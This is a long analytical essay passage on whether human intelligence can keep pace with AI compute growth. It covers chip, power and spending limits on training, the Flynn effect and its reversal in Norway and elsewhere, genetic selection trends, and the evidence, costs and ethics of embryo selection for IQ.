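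*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which returns diminish so severely that faster chips accomplish little more than old ones and Intel has no reason to build new factories. That part of the scenario has not happened. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending shows only that buyers expect large returns, and they could be wrong, but a fizzle as complete as Yudkowsky's would have discouraged them by now.

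### How long training compute can outrun chips

Training runs will probably stop getting longer first. A company that spends too long on one run may lose to a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms, and Epoch calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, training runs for the largest models will reach that limit around May 2027, though it could be any time from August 2025 to September 2029. Run length has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five, doubling every six and a half months, which is still more than three times as fast as Moore's Law.

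More chips would then have to supply most of the growth. But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin. If the largest training clusters grow 3.6-fold a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, they take a growing share of the world's supply. This can continue for now because the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, but their share cannot keep rising indefinitely.

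Power is a second constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates that the chips it tracks would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting other data-centre equipment. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. Each year, more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training runs have together roughly halved the power needed for a given amount of training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, demand for power would still multiply by about 2.5 each year. Two of those savings are also running out, because training runs are approaching their maximum length and precision can't fall below one bit per number.

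Memory can hold computers back even when chips and power are plentiful, because processors sit idle while they wait for data. Epoch's price-performance figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and it warns that slow memory or slow connections can make real performance much lower. Engineers are working on the problem, and TSMC's planned package for 2028 surrounds about ten large processors with 20 stacks of fast memory. For now the problem seems manageable, at least for running models. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

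Money is likely to be the tightest limit. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about four times a year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. If that growth continued, it would exceed $600 billion a year by late 2028 and $2.5 trillion by late 2029, more than the GDP of most countries. *Trends in AI* projects that its trends will continue through 2030, but spending growth this fast seems unlikely to last that long unless AI earns revenue on a scale no industry has approached.

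If budgets stopped growing, training compute could grow only as fast as price-performance, which improves by a factor of about 1.5 each year, close to the popular version of Moore's Law. Algorithms could still improve, though perhaps more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

### Which doubling time belongs on the graph

Transistors no longer double in density or halve in cost every two years. The performance that a dollar of AI hardware buys still doubles about every two years. Training compute is growing much faster than that, and the cost of abilities that machines already have is falling much faster. Whether the ability of the best machines doubles at any particular rate is unsettled, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure ability.

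The choice of doubling time makes a large difference to the argument about smarter people. If people became ten times as able, machines would need another 3.3 doublings to catch up. That would take 6.6 years with a two-year doubling time, or 5.6 years with the 1.7-year doubling time of AI chip price-performance. At the recent pace of training compute it would take 17 months, or about ten months if better algorithms are counted too. These calculations assume that ability grows in proportion to computing power, so they overstate how fast machines would catch up if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns.

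## Whether human ability has stood still without biotechnology

More than a century of intelligence testing provides a record to compare with the assumption that human ability is fixed. Average performance on these tests rose in most countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who first documented it systematically in the 1980s.

### A century of rising scores

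Publishers keep resetting the average IQ score to 100, so the rise in performance shows up only when people take old tests. If a sample averages 100 on a new test and 106 on one calibrated 20 years earlier, performance has risen by three points a decade. Military records are also useful, because some armies have tested nearly every young man in the country for decades.

Pietschnig and Voracek's *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million participants between 1909 and 2013. Full-scale IQ, which averages several kinds of test, rose 2.8 points a decade, or about 29 points (nearly two standard deviations) in all. A 2014 meta-analysis by Trahan and colleagues, cited in Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, found almost the same rate, 2.93 points a decade. Trahan and colleagues saw no sign of the rise slowing, but Pietschnig and Voracek found that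 it had slowed since the 1970s.

Scores also rose unevenly, by about 7 points a decade between the world wars but only about 2 during the Second World War. Pietschnig and Voracek suspect that poor nutrition and stress slowed the wartime gains, though they did not test this. They also found larger gains where GDP per person grew faster. Natural selection could not speed up and slow down this quickly, so the causes must be mainly environmental.

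### Higher scores or higher intelligence?

The figures are hard to believe if taken literally. The psychologist Ulric Neisser calculated that by the standards of 1997, American children of 1932 would have had an average IQ of about 80, and nearly a quarter would have appeared "deficient". At the top of the scale, if the whole bell curve had moved up by 29 points since 1909, about one person in seven would now score as high as one in 740 did then.

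One possible explanation is that the gains were concentrated among low scorers. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a recent review, reports that Danish conscripts' scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s mainly at the lower percentiles, perhaps because Danish schools concentrated on weaker students. Such a rise would do little to produce the additional geniuses that people like Benson-Tilsen want.

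Alternatively, people may have improved at particular tests without gaining general intelligence, or g. If g had risen, scores should have risen on every kind of test, and most on the tests that depend most on g. Pietschnig and Voracek found that fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems, such as continuing a number series) rose by 4.1 points a decade. Crystallized intelligence (knowledge, such as vocabulary) rose by only 2.1 and almost stopped rising after 1987. They classed knowledge tests as depending most on g and fluid tests as depending least, so by their classification the pattern is the opposite of what a rise in g should produce.

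That classification is open to question, because many psychologists regard fluid reasoning as close to the core of g. Some earlier studies found larger gains on tests more closely related to g, others found smaller gains, and others found no relationship.

The meaning of test scores may also have changed. To compare generations fairly, a test must give the same score to equally able people born 50 years apart, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Practice with abstract puzzles could raise scores without raising ability, and words going out of fashion could lower scores without lowering ability. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a newer meta-analysis from the University of Vienna, finds that tests often lack measurement invariance, which limits what can be concluded from changes in scores.

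Researchers have looked for evidence outside intelligence tests. Pietschnig and Voracek mention that top chess players have become younger, tournament bridge has improved, and scientists publish more papers and patents. But chess players now train with computers, and there are far more scientists than there used to be. All of these changes could have happened without people becoming more intelligent.

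### What Norwegian brothers reveal

Scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall in several rich countries. One proposed reason is that people with lower scores have more children, so genetic changes in the population push scores down, though better schools and nutrition offset this for a time. Immigration could also lower the average by changing which families are in the sample.

In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested these explanations by comparing brothers. Norway gives young men a cognitive test when it calls them up for military service, and the researchers had scores for most men born between 1962 and 1991. They linked the scores to official records of each man's parents and siblings. Average scores for first-born sons rose up to the 1975 birth year, then fell.

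Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, and a younger brother is no more likely than an older one to inherit the worse ones. If the average score across families fell because low-scoring families had more children, or because new families arrived, brothers born years apart would still show no decline beyond the slightly lower scores that later-born children tend to get.

The brothers did show a decline. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) explain that they first used all the data and assumed that brothers' scores varied randomly around a family average. Scores within families rose until about 1975 and then fell, but the fall was much smaller than the one between families. On its own, this result would not have ruled out a genetic explanation.

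They then used only families whose first two children were boys, and corrected for three problems. First, a boy with a very high score has usually been lucky in ways his brother won't be, so his brother tends to score closer to the average. Second, the gap between older and younger brothers can change over time, for instance if more younger brothers finish school. Third, more men were missing scores in the later years, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the true decline was larger than in the raw data. With these corrections, the trends within and between families matched completely.

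This is strong evidence against changing genes or family composition as the main cause in Norway. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also found that low-scoring men had fewer children than others. But comparing brothers can't show what changed in their environment, or whether the men became less intelligent or only less suited to the test. According to the Nordic review, arithmetic and vocabulary scores fell most sharply, and one group of researchers blamed digital calculation and outdated vocabulary questions.

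### Newer results from other countries

The Vienna meta-analysis combines more than 3,000 changes in scores from over two million people, with data up to 2025. Depending on the ability, scores fell by as much as 1.1 points a decade or rose by as much as 3.0, so a single rate for "IQ" now hides much of the variation between abilities.

Denmark shows a similar pattern to Norway, with conscripts' scores stagnating or falling slightly in the 1990s cohorts after decades of gains. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites reviews that found declines in seven European countries, and in 13 countries when other continents were included. ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* describes a US study in which overall scores fell over 13 years, with the largest falls among people aged 18 to 22 and those with less education.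 The participants were volunteers on a website, so a change in who chose to take the test could explain part of the fall.

Other groups still show gains. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* covers more than 128,000 people and reports that later-born older adults do better on some measures but not all. This is compatible with falling scores among young men, because today's older adults grew up while scores were still rising. Polytechnique Insights' *Declining global IQ* cites a meta-analysis that estimates recent gains at 2.9 points a decade in Brazil, Russia, India and China, 2 in the richest countries and 0.4 in the poorest.

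*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* tracked the scores of Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. From 1992 to 2007, scores rose on all 12 subtests, but only three subtests had data up to 2016, and scores on one of those, verbal analogies, fell by 3 points a decade. The study had only about 170 to 200 participants. Its largest gain, in verbal arithmetic, amounts to more than 35 points in 15 years, which is probably due more to the sample than to a change in Austrians' ability.

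Some researchers doubt that there is a general reversal. *To g or Not to g?* reports that they accept the rise may have slowed but think reported declines may come from flaws in the methods. The Norwegian decline is difficult to dismiss as a sampling problem because the data cover most of the country's young men. It is less clear whether intelligence itself has declined.

### How fast natural selection is moving

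Genes linked to education have also been changing, though extremely slowly. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a polygenic score for 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants, and this one predicted how long people stay in education. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

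Women whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children (the average was 2.84) and had their first child about seven months later. The whole difference in number of children came from births to mothers aged 21 or younger.

To convert the decline into IQ points, Kong and colleagues tested 1,577 Icelanders and found that one SD of the polygenic score corresponded to 3.8 points. The measured decline therefore equals 0.038 points a decade. But the score accounts for only 3.74 percent of the variation in education, and the researchers assumed that a complete score would account for 30 percent, about eight times as much. If the missing variants behave like the known ones, the complete score falls √8 times as fast, and each SD of it corresponds to √8 times as many IQ points. The loss is then about eight times as large, or 0.30 points a decade.

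Over a 30-year generation, that is a decline of about 0.1 points based on the variants measured, or 0.9 by extrapolation. Stewart-Williams, in *Natural Selection in Modern Humans*, quotes a later study that estimated 0.6 points a generation. Even at the highest of these rates, the average would take 500 years to fall by one SD. The Flynn effect raised scores ten times as fast. The extrapolated rate of 0.30 points a decade also fits the Norwegian results, because it would have lowered scores by only about half a point between the men born in 1975 and those born in 1991.

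Kong and colleagues wrote that "the human race is genetically far from being stagnant", which is true on an evolutionary timescale. They also stressed that a different society could change the speed or direction of selection. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites Swedish records in which men with higher test scores had more children. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education ran in opposite directions for men and women. The Swedish and Estonian findings concern test scores and schooling, which can change differently from genes. In Iceland, men with higher polygenic scores had fewer children, but men with more education did not.

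### Thinking with tools

The futurist Cascio (2009) argued in The Atlantic that people were already making themselves smarter without waiting for evolution. Writing and printing had extended memory and let people share ideas, and the internet, simulation software and drugs that improve concentration were now extending human abilities further. He thought people and their tools were becoming "cognitively inseparable". In reply, a writer at the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, called human-level intelligence "a moving target". The writer argued that engineers invent AI one piece at a time, and that people use each piece to improve their own thinking before anyone combines the pieces into a complete mind.

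The catch-up formula changes if the target is also improving. If machine ability doubles every d years and the target every h years, machines catch up after log₂(H/M) / (1/d − 1/h) years. Suppose machines are ten doublings behind and double every two years. They reach a fixed target in 20 years, but they need 25 years if the target doubles every ten years. Machines never reach a target that improves as fast as they do.

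A person using an AI could be such a target, because every improvement in the AI also improves what the pair can do. But the pair could stay ahead of the AI alone even if the person contributed almost nothing. The Foresight writer accepted that machines would almost certainly surpass individual people, and denied only that they would surpass civilization, "because they're part of civilization". This argument has the same weakness as Kurzweil's "human-technology civilization", since it would hold even if machines did all the thinking.

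Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish between a tool and an enhancement. A calculator helps someone get the right answer to a hard multiplication by doing the mathematics for them, but it leaves their own ability unchanged. Erler and Müller call any technological improvement in mental performance "intellectual augmentation" and reserve "enhancement" for cases where the person's own functioning changes. They acknowledge a challenge from the extended mind thesis, the view that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Someone who accepts that view may count the calculator's ability as the user's own.

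In *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence*, Nielsen suggests giving an IQ test to two groups, only one of which can use the web. The difference in scores would show how much the web helps, but not whether it changes the people who use it. To find that out, researchers would have to compare regular web users with similar non-users, and test both groups without the web. If one group used an AI instead of the web, researchers would also need to test the AI alone, since a group that copied its answers would score as well as the AI did.

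Tools could weaken unaided thinking. In 2008 Nicholas Carr argued in The Atlantic that the internet was making deep concentration harder. Cascio replied that the tools for managing information were still immature, and that complex media trained fluid intelligence. The Flynn effect gives only weak support to the second claim. Fluid scores rose most, but they were already rising in the 1920s, and Pietschnig and Voracek note substantial gains in countries where people had little access to modern technology.

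If digital calculation caused the fall in Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic, that fall would fit Carr's worry. The loss may not matter much for arithmetic, because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. It would matter more with AI systems, which still make mistakes, if people lost the skills needed to notice those mistakes.

### Which kind of ability is fixed

Human intelligence has stayed nearly fixed in only one of the three senses, inherited biology. Kong's extrapolated rate would change average IQ by 0.3 points in a decade, while at the recent pace the computation a dollar buys in AI chips would grow nearly 60-fold. A forecaster can safely ignore natural selection, but deliberate genetic change could be much faster.

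Test scores have not stayed fixed, but they are unlikely to rise fast enough for people to keep up with machines. Even if scores everywhere rose again at their twentieth-century rate, the average would increase by only about six points in 20 years, and in some of the richest countries it is falling. What people can do with tools has improved far more, but much of that improvement comes from the machines, so it cannot show that people themselves are keeping pace.

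## How much choosing among embryos can add

Embryo selection, one method of deliberate genetic change, is already on sale. Couples who conceive by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often end up with several embryos, and a company can rank them by predicted intelligence so that the parents can implant the top-ranked one. Selection doesn't alter DNA, and the child is one the couple could have had anyway, so the gain depends on how much a couple's embryos differ and how well anyone can predict the differences.

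### From eggs to a ranking

IVF begins with weeks of hormone treatment to make several eggs mature at once. A doctor removes the eggs in a minor operation, and the clinic fertilises them and lets the embryos grow. A typical cycle gives three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*). A laboratory then takes a few cells from the part of each embryo that will become the placenta and reads their DNA.

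Clinics have been able to check embryos for extra chromosomes or a single harmful mutation for over two decades, as Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* points out. Intelligence is harder to predict because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect. Companies predict it with a polygenic score, which Kong and colleagues also used to track genetic change in Iceland. Researchers first run a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which compares the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and estimates how strongly each variant is associated with higher test results. Companies then score an embryo by multiplying the number of copies it carries of each variant (zero, one or two) by that variant's estimated effect and adding up the results.

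Researchers test a score on people whose data they didn't use to build it. They usually report the share of the trait's variation that the score explains, which is the square of the correlation between the score and the trait. A score that correlates 0.4 with intelligence therefore explains 16 percent of the variation.

### Calculating the gain

The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos, compared with choosing one at random, is:

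gain in IQ points = E(n) × 0.71 × r × 15

E(n) is how far, on average, the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

The factor of 0.71 accounts for the resemblance between siblings. Each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, so the variance of scores among full siblings is half the variance in the population. The SD is the square root of the variance, so the SD among siblings is √½, or about 0.71, times the population's. If couples tend to have similar genes for intelligence, this ratio is a little lower.

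The correlation r is the within-family accuracy, or how well differences in score between siblings predict differences in their intelligence. Multiplying by 15 converts standard deviations to IQ points. With ten embryos and an r of 0.45, the highest accuracy currently claimed, the gain is 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15, or a little over 7 points.

This assumes that the top embryo becomes a baby, but many embryos fail to implant or miscarry. If the clinic transfers embryos in order of rank and each has an even chance of success, the parents often get their second or third choice:

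| Embryos | Gain if the best always succeeds | Gain if half of transfers succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 7.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 20 | 8.9 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 12.0 points | 10.8 points |
| 1,000 | 15.5 points | 14.5 points |

Going from ten embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Karavani and colleagues put the increase at 1.7 times, but they used an approximation that is too low for large numbers of embryos. Nobody can safely collect 1,000 eggs. Making eggs from other cells might one day remove that limit, but it matters more for the repeated selection discussed in the next section.

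Real patients may gain much less than the table suggests. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen (2016) used records from two groups of IVF patients to model every loss between egg collection and birth. With the best score available in 2016, choosing among ten healthy embryos would in theory have added about 3 points, but Branwen estimated that the patients would have gained only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If today's better score raised these gains in proportion, they would now be between 1 and 1.7 points. People who use IVF because they are infertile tend to have few good embryos, so a young and fertile couple could expect more. The mother's age makes a large difference, since about 35 percent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when she is 35 and about 60 percent when she is 40.

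### Why a score has to work between siblings

A score can predict intelligence well among unrelated people but rank a couple's embryos poorly. Parents with variants linked to long education may also give their children more books and better schools. The effects that a GWAS of unrelated people estimates for those variants then include part of the effect of the home. They can also include part of the effect of living in a prosperous region, if a variant is common there for historical reasons. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction can't help anyone choose between them.

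Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, measured the problem with data from about 178,000 siblings, though only some had taken cognitive tests. They compared each person's number of copies of a variant with the average for that person's family. If one sister has two copies and the other has one, the family average is 1.5, and they tested whether the sister with half a copy more than average also does better. Which sister inherits the extra copy is random, so the difference in their results can't come from having different parents.

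The estimated effects of genetic variants on cognitive ability were 22 percent smaller within families than among people in general (95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 37 percent). The estimated effects on education were 47 percent smaller. The share of variation in cognitive ability that common variants could explain fell from 24 percent among people in general to 14 percent within families.

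In *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects*, Young and colleagues (2022) found a larger discrepancy between the effects that variants have on the person who carries them and the effects a standard GWAS reports. For cognitive ability, the correlation between the two was only 0.49. In *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024) used simulations and family data to argue that sibling comparisons also have problems, because they generally fail to isolate a score's direct effects.

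### Herasight's result

In April 2026, researchers at Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, published the strongest result so far. They built a score mainly from the UK Biobank, a large British research database, and set aside the siblings in it for testing. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the score correlated 0.406 with results on a short reasoning test, explaining 16.4 percent of the variation. The company says earlier scores explained no more than 10 percent.

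Within families, the figure fell only to 0.355 in the British test, a loss of about 12 percent. In a second test, on 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten, it fell from 0.380 to 0.363. The British loss is within the range that Howe and colleagues found. Herasight had left out data on education, where the within-family loss is much larger than for cognitive ability. But Herasight's researchers acknowledge that another recent dataset showed a larger drop.

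The company then corrected for measurement error in the tests. The British test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so a person's result depends partly on luck. When people took it twice, their results correlated at 0.607. The standard correction divides the score's correlation by the square root of that number, which gives 0.355 / √0.607 = 0.456. Combining the British and American samples gives about 0.45, the r used above.

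Everyone who wrote the paper works for Herasight and owns shares in it. They withheld the exact method and the weight given to each variant because the company sells the score. All three reviewers had asked for these details. Two accepted the refusal, and the third strongly recommended rejection. The journal published the paper with an editor's note stating that nobody can independently verify how much variation the score explains, though other findings can be checked, and that publication was not an endorsement. One of the journal's associate editors consults for the company, but according to the note, he had no part in the decision.

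The secrecy matters because the score is surprisingly good for the data behind it. Karavani and colleagues give a formula for the share of variation a score should explain:

r² = h² / (1 + M / (N × h²))

Here h² is the largest share of variation that common variants could explain, N is the number of people in the GWAS, and M is the number of effectively independent variants. If M is chosen to match their own 2019 score, a score as good as Herasight's would need data on about two and a half million people, whereas Herasight had results on its main test from about 182,000.

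The company says it made up the difference by adding data on related traits and using better statistics. That may well be true, because the 2019 score used a simple method, so the formula exaggerates the shortfall. Herasight also repeated its analysis with a score built from published data, and says this confirmed that a score keeps most of its accuracy within families. But outsiders can't use that result to check how good the company's own score is.

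### How much depends on test error

Before Herasight's paper appeared, the geneticist Sasha Gusev made the best-known case against selecting for IQ in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He treated the 14 percent found by Howe and colleagues as the most that any score based on common variants could reach. In his simulation of 100,000 families each choosing among ten embryos, selection added at most 6 IQ points, and about 3.5 with the scores he considered current.

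Herasight's figure of 0.45 corresponds to 20 percent of the variation, which looks as though it has broken through Gusev's ceiling. But Herasight corrected for test error and Gusev did not. The formula for the gain shows how much of the disagreement this explains:

| Source of the correlation | r | Gain from ten embryos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 score | 0.21 | About 3 points |
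| Herasight, uncorrected | 0.355 | 5.8 points |
| Gusev's ceiling, uncorrected | 0.37 | 6.1 points |
| Herasight, corrected | 0.45 | 7.3 points |
| Gusev's ceiling, with the British correction | 0.48 | 7.8 points |

Herasight's score is just under the ceiling with or without the correction. (The corrected ceiling is only illustrative, because Howe and colleagues combined several tests, some of which were more reliable than the British one.) The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether the scores of 2026 are really so close to the limit, and whether 6 or 7 points are worth having. Gusev thinks such gains are minimal and notes that one person's results on IQ tests taken a month apart typically differ by 8 points. That comparison is a little unfair, because the random differences cancel out when averaged over many children, while the gain remains.

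The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability, not the child's luck on a five-minute test, and DNA can't affect that luck. But repeating a test of verbal and numerical reasoning shows how reliably it measures those skills, which are not the same as general cognitive ability (g). Herasight checked this by estimating g from several tests and got almost the same result, 0.44 in both countries.

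A score that also used rare variants could exceed Gusev's ceiling. Herasight cites recent work suggesting that common and rare variants together explain 33 to 40 percent of the variation in cognitive ability. If a score captured all 40 percent and worked as well between siblings as between unrelated people, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 10 IQ points.

### Older and more hopeful estimates

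Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known early estimate in 2014. They calculated that choosing one embryo in ten would add 11.5 IQ points, assuming that predictable differences among a couple's embryos have an SD of 7.5 points (1.54 × 7.5 is 11.5). In the formula used here, that SD corresponds to an r of 0.71, or a score that explains half of all variation in intelligence. On the same assumption, choosing one in two would add 4.2 points, one in 100 would add 18.8, and one in 1,000 would add 24.3.

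Herasight claims that choosing among ten embryos can deliver nearly two-thirds of the gain in intelligence that Shulman and Bostrom estimated twelve years earlier. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is best read as what near-perfect prediction might achieve, and even that is less than one standard deviation.

Stephen Hsu's feedback loop, in which cleverer people improve genetic prediction, depended on predictions becoming much better once researchers had data from about a million people. Education offers a partial test. When researchers increased the number of people in their GWAS from about 300,000 to 1.1 million, the share of variation in education that a genetic score explained rose from 3.2 to 11 percent. Nobody has published a GWAS of a million people's intelligence-test results. When fitted to the 2019 score, the formula from Karavani and colleagues suggests that a score from such a study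 would explain about 11 percent of the variation in IQ, and that choosing among ten embryos would add about 5 points. Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 7 points with data from ten million people.

Hsu was right that more data would help, and if Herasight's result holds up, better methods have reached his goal with fewer IQ tests than he expected. But more data can only bring a score's accuracy closer to the limit that DNA sets. Beyond that, geneticists could add more only by increasing the number of embryos or improving the method of changing them.

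### What happens to one child and to the extremes

A gain of 7 points is an average, so parents who pay for it may well be disappointed. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents choosing among ten embryos with a score that explains 15 percent of the variation in IQ. Even if the rest of the child's heredity were known from the parents, the child's IQ could be anywhere from 88 to 125, with about a one-in-four chance of being below 100.

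They also tested the idea on real families. No children chosen by score had grown up yet, so they took 28 large families and treated the siblings, about ten per family, as if they were embryos. They used height, which can be predicted from DNA more accurately than IQ can. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family's average in five. Across all the families, though, the average gain was close to the one predicted.

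*What embryo selection can't do (yet)* notes that companies have offered polygenic screening only since 2019, so the oldest children born after it are still very young. A 2025 review, *Foretelling the Future*, says the practice is experimental and most of the evidence for it comes from models.

The gain matters more among the highest scorers. About one person in 32,000 scores over 160, four SDs above average. Raising everyone's score by a little over 7 points would make such people about seven times as common, or one in 4,500. The actual increase would probably be four or five times, because always choosing the top embryo also makes the selected children's scores slightly more alike.

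But very few children would be selected this way, because IVF accounts for only 2 to 3 percent of American births, or about 90,000 a year. If all those families chose among ten embryos and got the full gain, the number of their children with IQs above 160 would rise from about three a year to between 13 and 20. The whole country already has over 100 such births a year. The average IQ of all American children born that year would rise by less than a fifth of a point.

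### Price and ancestry

The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed the industry in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), when Herasight launched. He disclosed that he had used Herasight's service on his own embryos and that the company had asked him to write about its research. He reported that a cycle of IVF cost about $15,000 in the United States. Herasight charged another $53,250 for screening, for a claimed gain of about 6 points from five embryos. A rival, Nucleus, charged $9,249 for a claimed gain of one point.

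Alexander calculated that a point of IQ is worth about $670 a year in salary, so 6 points would add about $161,000 over a 40-year career. That is much more than even the expensive service costs, but the parents pay at once and the child earns the money decades later. If the career starts at 22, the extra earnings are worth less than $25,000 at birth, discounted at 5 percent a year.

The scores also work best for white customers, because most of the data come from people of European ancestry. A score often relies on genetic variants that are only near the ones that affect the trait, and which variants occur together differs between populations. In Herasight's American sample, the effect of its score was 89 percent as large in Hispanic Americans as in European Americans, 66 percent as large in African Americans, and 59 percent as large in East Asian Americans. A gain of 7.3 points for white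 parents would be about 4.8 for Black parents.

### Side effects on other traits

Many variants affect more than one trait, so choosing for IQ also changes other things. Most psychiatric disorders become less likely as genetic scores for IQ rise, but autism and anorexia become more likely. Gusev reports genetic correlations with IQ of 0.21 for autism, 0.06 for anorexia and −0.25 for conscientiousness. The last is worrying if the purpose is to produce careful AI researchers. Selecting for education instead could multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4.

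Herasight looked for such effects in 20 psychological traits among American children. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and fewer behavioural problems, and they did not have more autistic symptoms. But the company compared children from different families here, so advantages at home could have hidden a harmful effect of the variants.

Alexander replies that parents whose child got into Harvard would not worry about a slightly higher risk of anorexia, so they should not mind the same combination when it results from embryo selection. This is a good answer when the risk is small and known, but less so when nobody has measured it within families, because the parents then don't know how much risk they are accepting. Breeding for production has given dairy cattle and chickens serious health problems, though breeders selected them far more intensively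 than anyone can select among ten embryos.

### Law and the professional bodies

When Karavani and colleagues reviewed the law in 2019, the United States did not regulate what clinics could test embryos for. Much of Europe allowed testing only for a high risk of serious disease. Britain kept a list of permitted conditions, and Israel and China did not allow selection for traits. Embryo selection for IQ was therefore plainly legal in only a few countries, but these included the United States, where most of the companies operate.

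*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, reports that fertility clinics do not offer polygenic screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready. One reason, given in *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* (2024), is that the scores are more informative about populations than about individuals. Alexander finds the societies' statements vague and complains that they treat imperfect prediction as if it were no prediction. He is right that an imperfect score can still be useful on average. But clinics usually have evidence from patients before they make something standard care, and for intelligence there is none yet.

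### Fairness and eugenics

Martschenko and Trejo (2026) compare the industry with *Gattaca*, a 1997 film about a society divided into genetic haves and have-nots. They quote Hsu as saying people would be interested in a test that made a child three times as likely to get into MIT. A gain of 7 IQ points would roughly triple a child's chance of scoring above 133, so a threefold increase is not absurd, although MIT does not admit people by IQ.

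Alexander answers that rich parents already buy tutors and health care, and that new technologies usually start expensive and become cheap. Sequencing a genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and costs about $100 now. But the price of IVF has barely fallen in 25 years, and even if it fell, women would still have to go through the hormones and the operation. A government could pay for embryo selection, as Israel already does for IVF. That would help poorer parents, but those who would rather conceive naturally might feel pressure to use it for fear that their children would be left behind.

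Another objection comes from history. Francis Galton invented eugenics in the hope of breeding more intelligent people, and several countries later used it to justify sterilising people by force. *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams*, published in an advocacy group's Biopolitical Times, linked this history to Hsu's company, Genomic Prediction. Defenders of selection reply that the great wrong was coercion, and that parents now choose for themselves. The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further, arguing that parents are obliged to select the best children they can.

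The lack of coercion is an important difference, but it doesn't answer every form of the objection. Psychiatric geneticists have warned that screening embryos for mental illness could increase stigma. Alexander says that this argument would forbid every medical treatment. But treatment helps a patient who already exists, while selection means that a different person is born. Somebody with the condition could reasonably see selection, but not treatment, as a judgement about people like them.

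Public support for embryo screening seems to depend on what it is used for. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (2024), a survey of about 1,400 people, 81 percent approved of screening for cancer risk and 77 percent for Alzheimer's disease, but fewer approved of screening for traits.

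## How far repeated selection and gene editing could go

With today's scores, choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 7 IQ points at most. *Superbabies putting the pieces together* points out that parents with five embryos will almost certainly not find a one-in-a-million child among them. To do better, a laboratory would have to repeat the selection over several generations, choose the chromosomes that go into an embryo, or rewrite the DNA. Nobody is known to have raised a child's intelligence in any of these ways, so all the estimates of what they could add are calculations, ranging from a point or two to more than a thousand.

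### Several generations in a laboratory

Iterated embryo selection would fit many generations of breeding into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, set out four steps, which the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
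3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough.

Ten rounds of selection would take about five years, compared with nearly three centuries for ten human generations, because the embryos don't have to grow into adults between rounds. Shulman described the method in 2009, although a reader of *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* traced it to a 1998 paper by Haley and Visscher, who study animal breeding.

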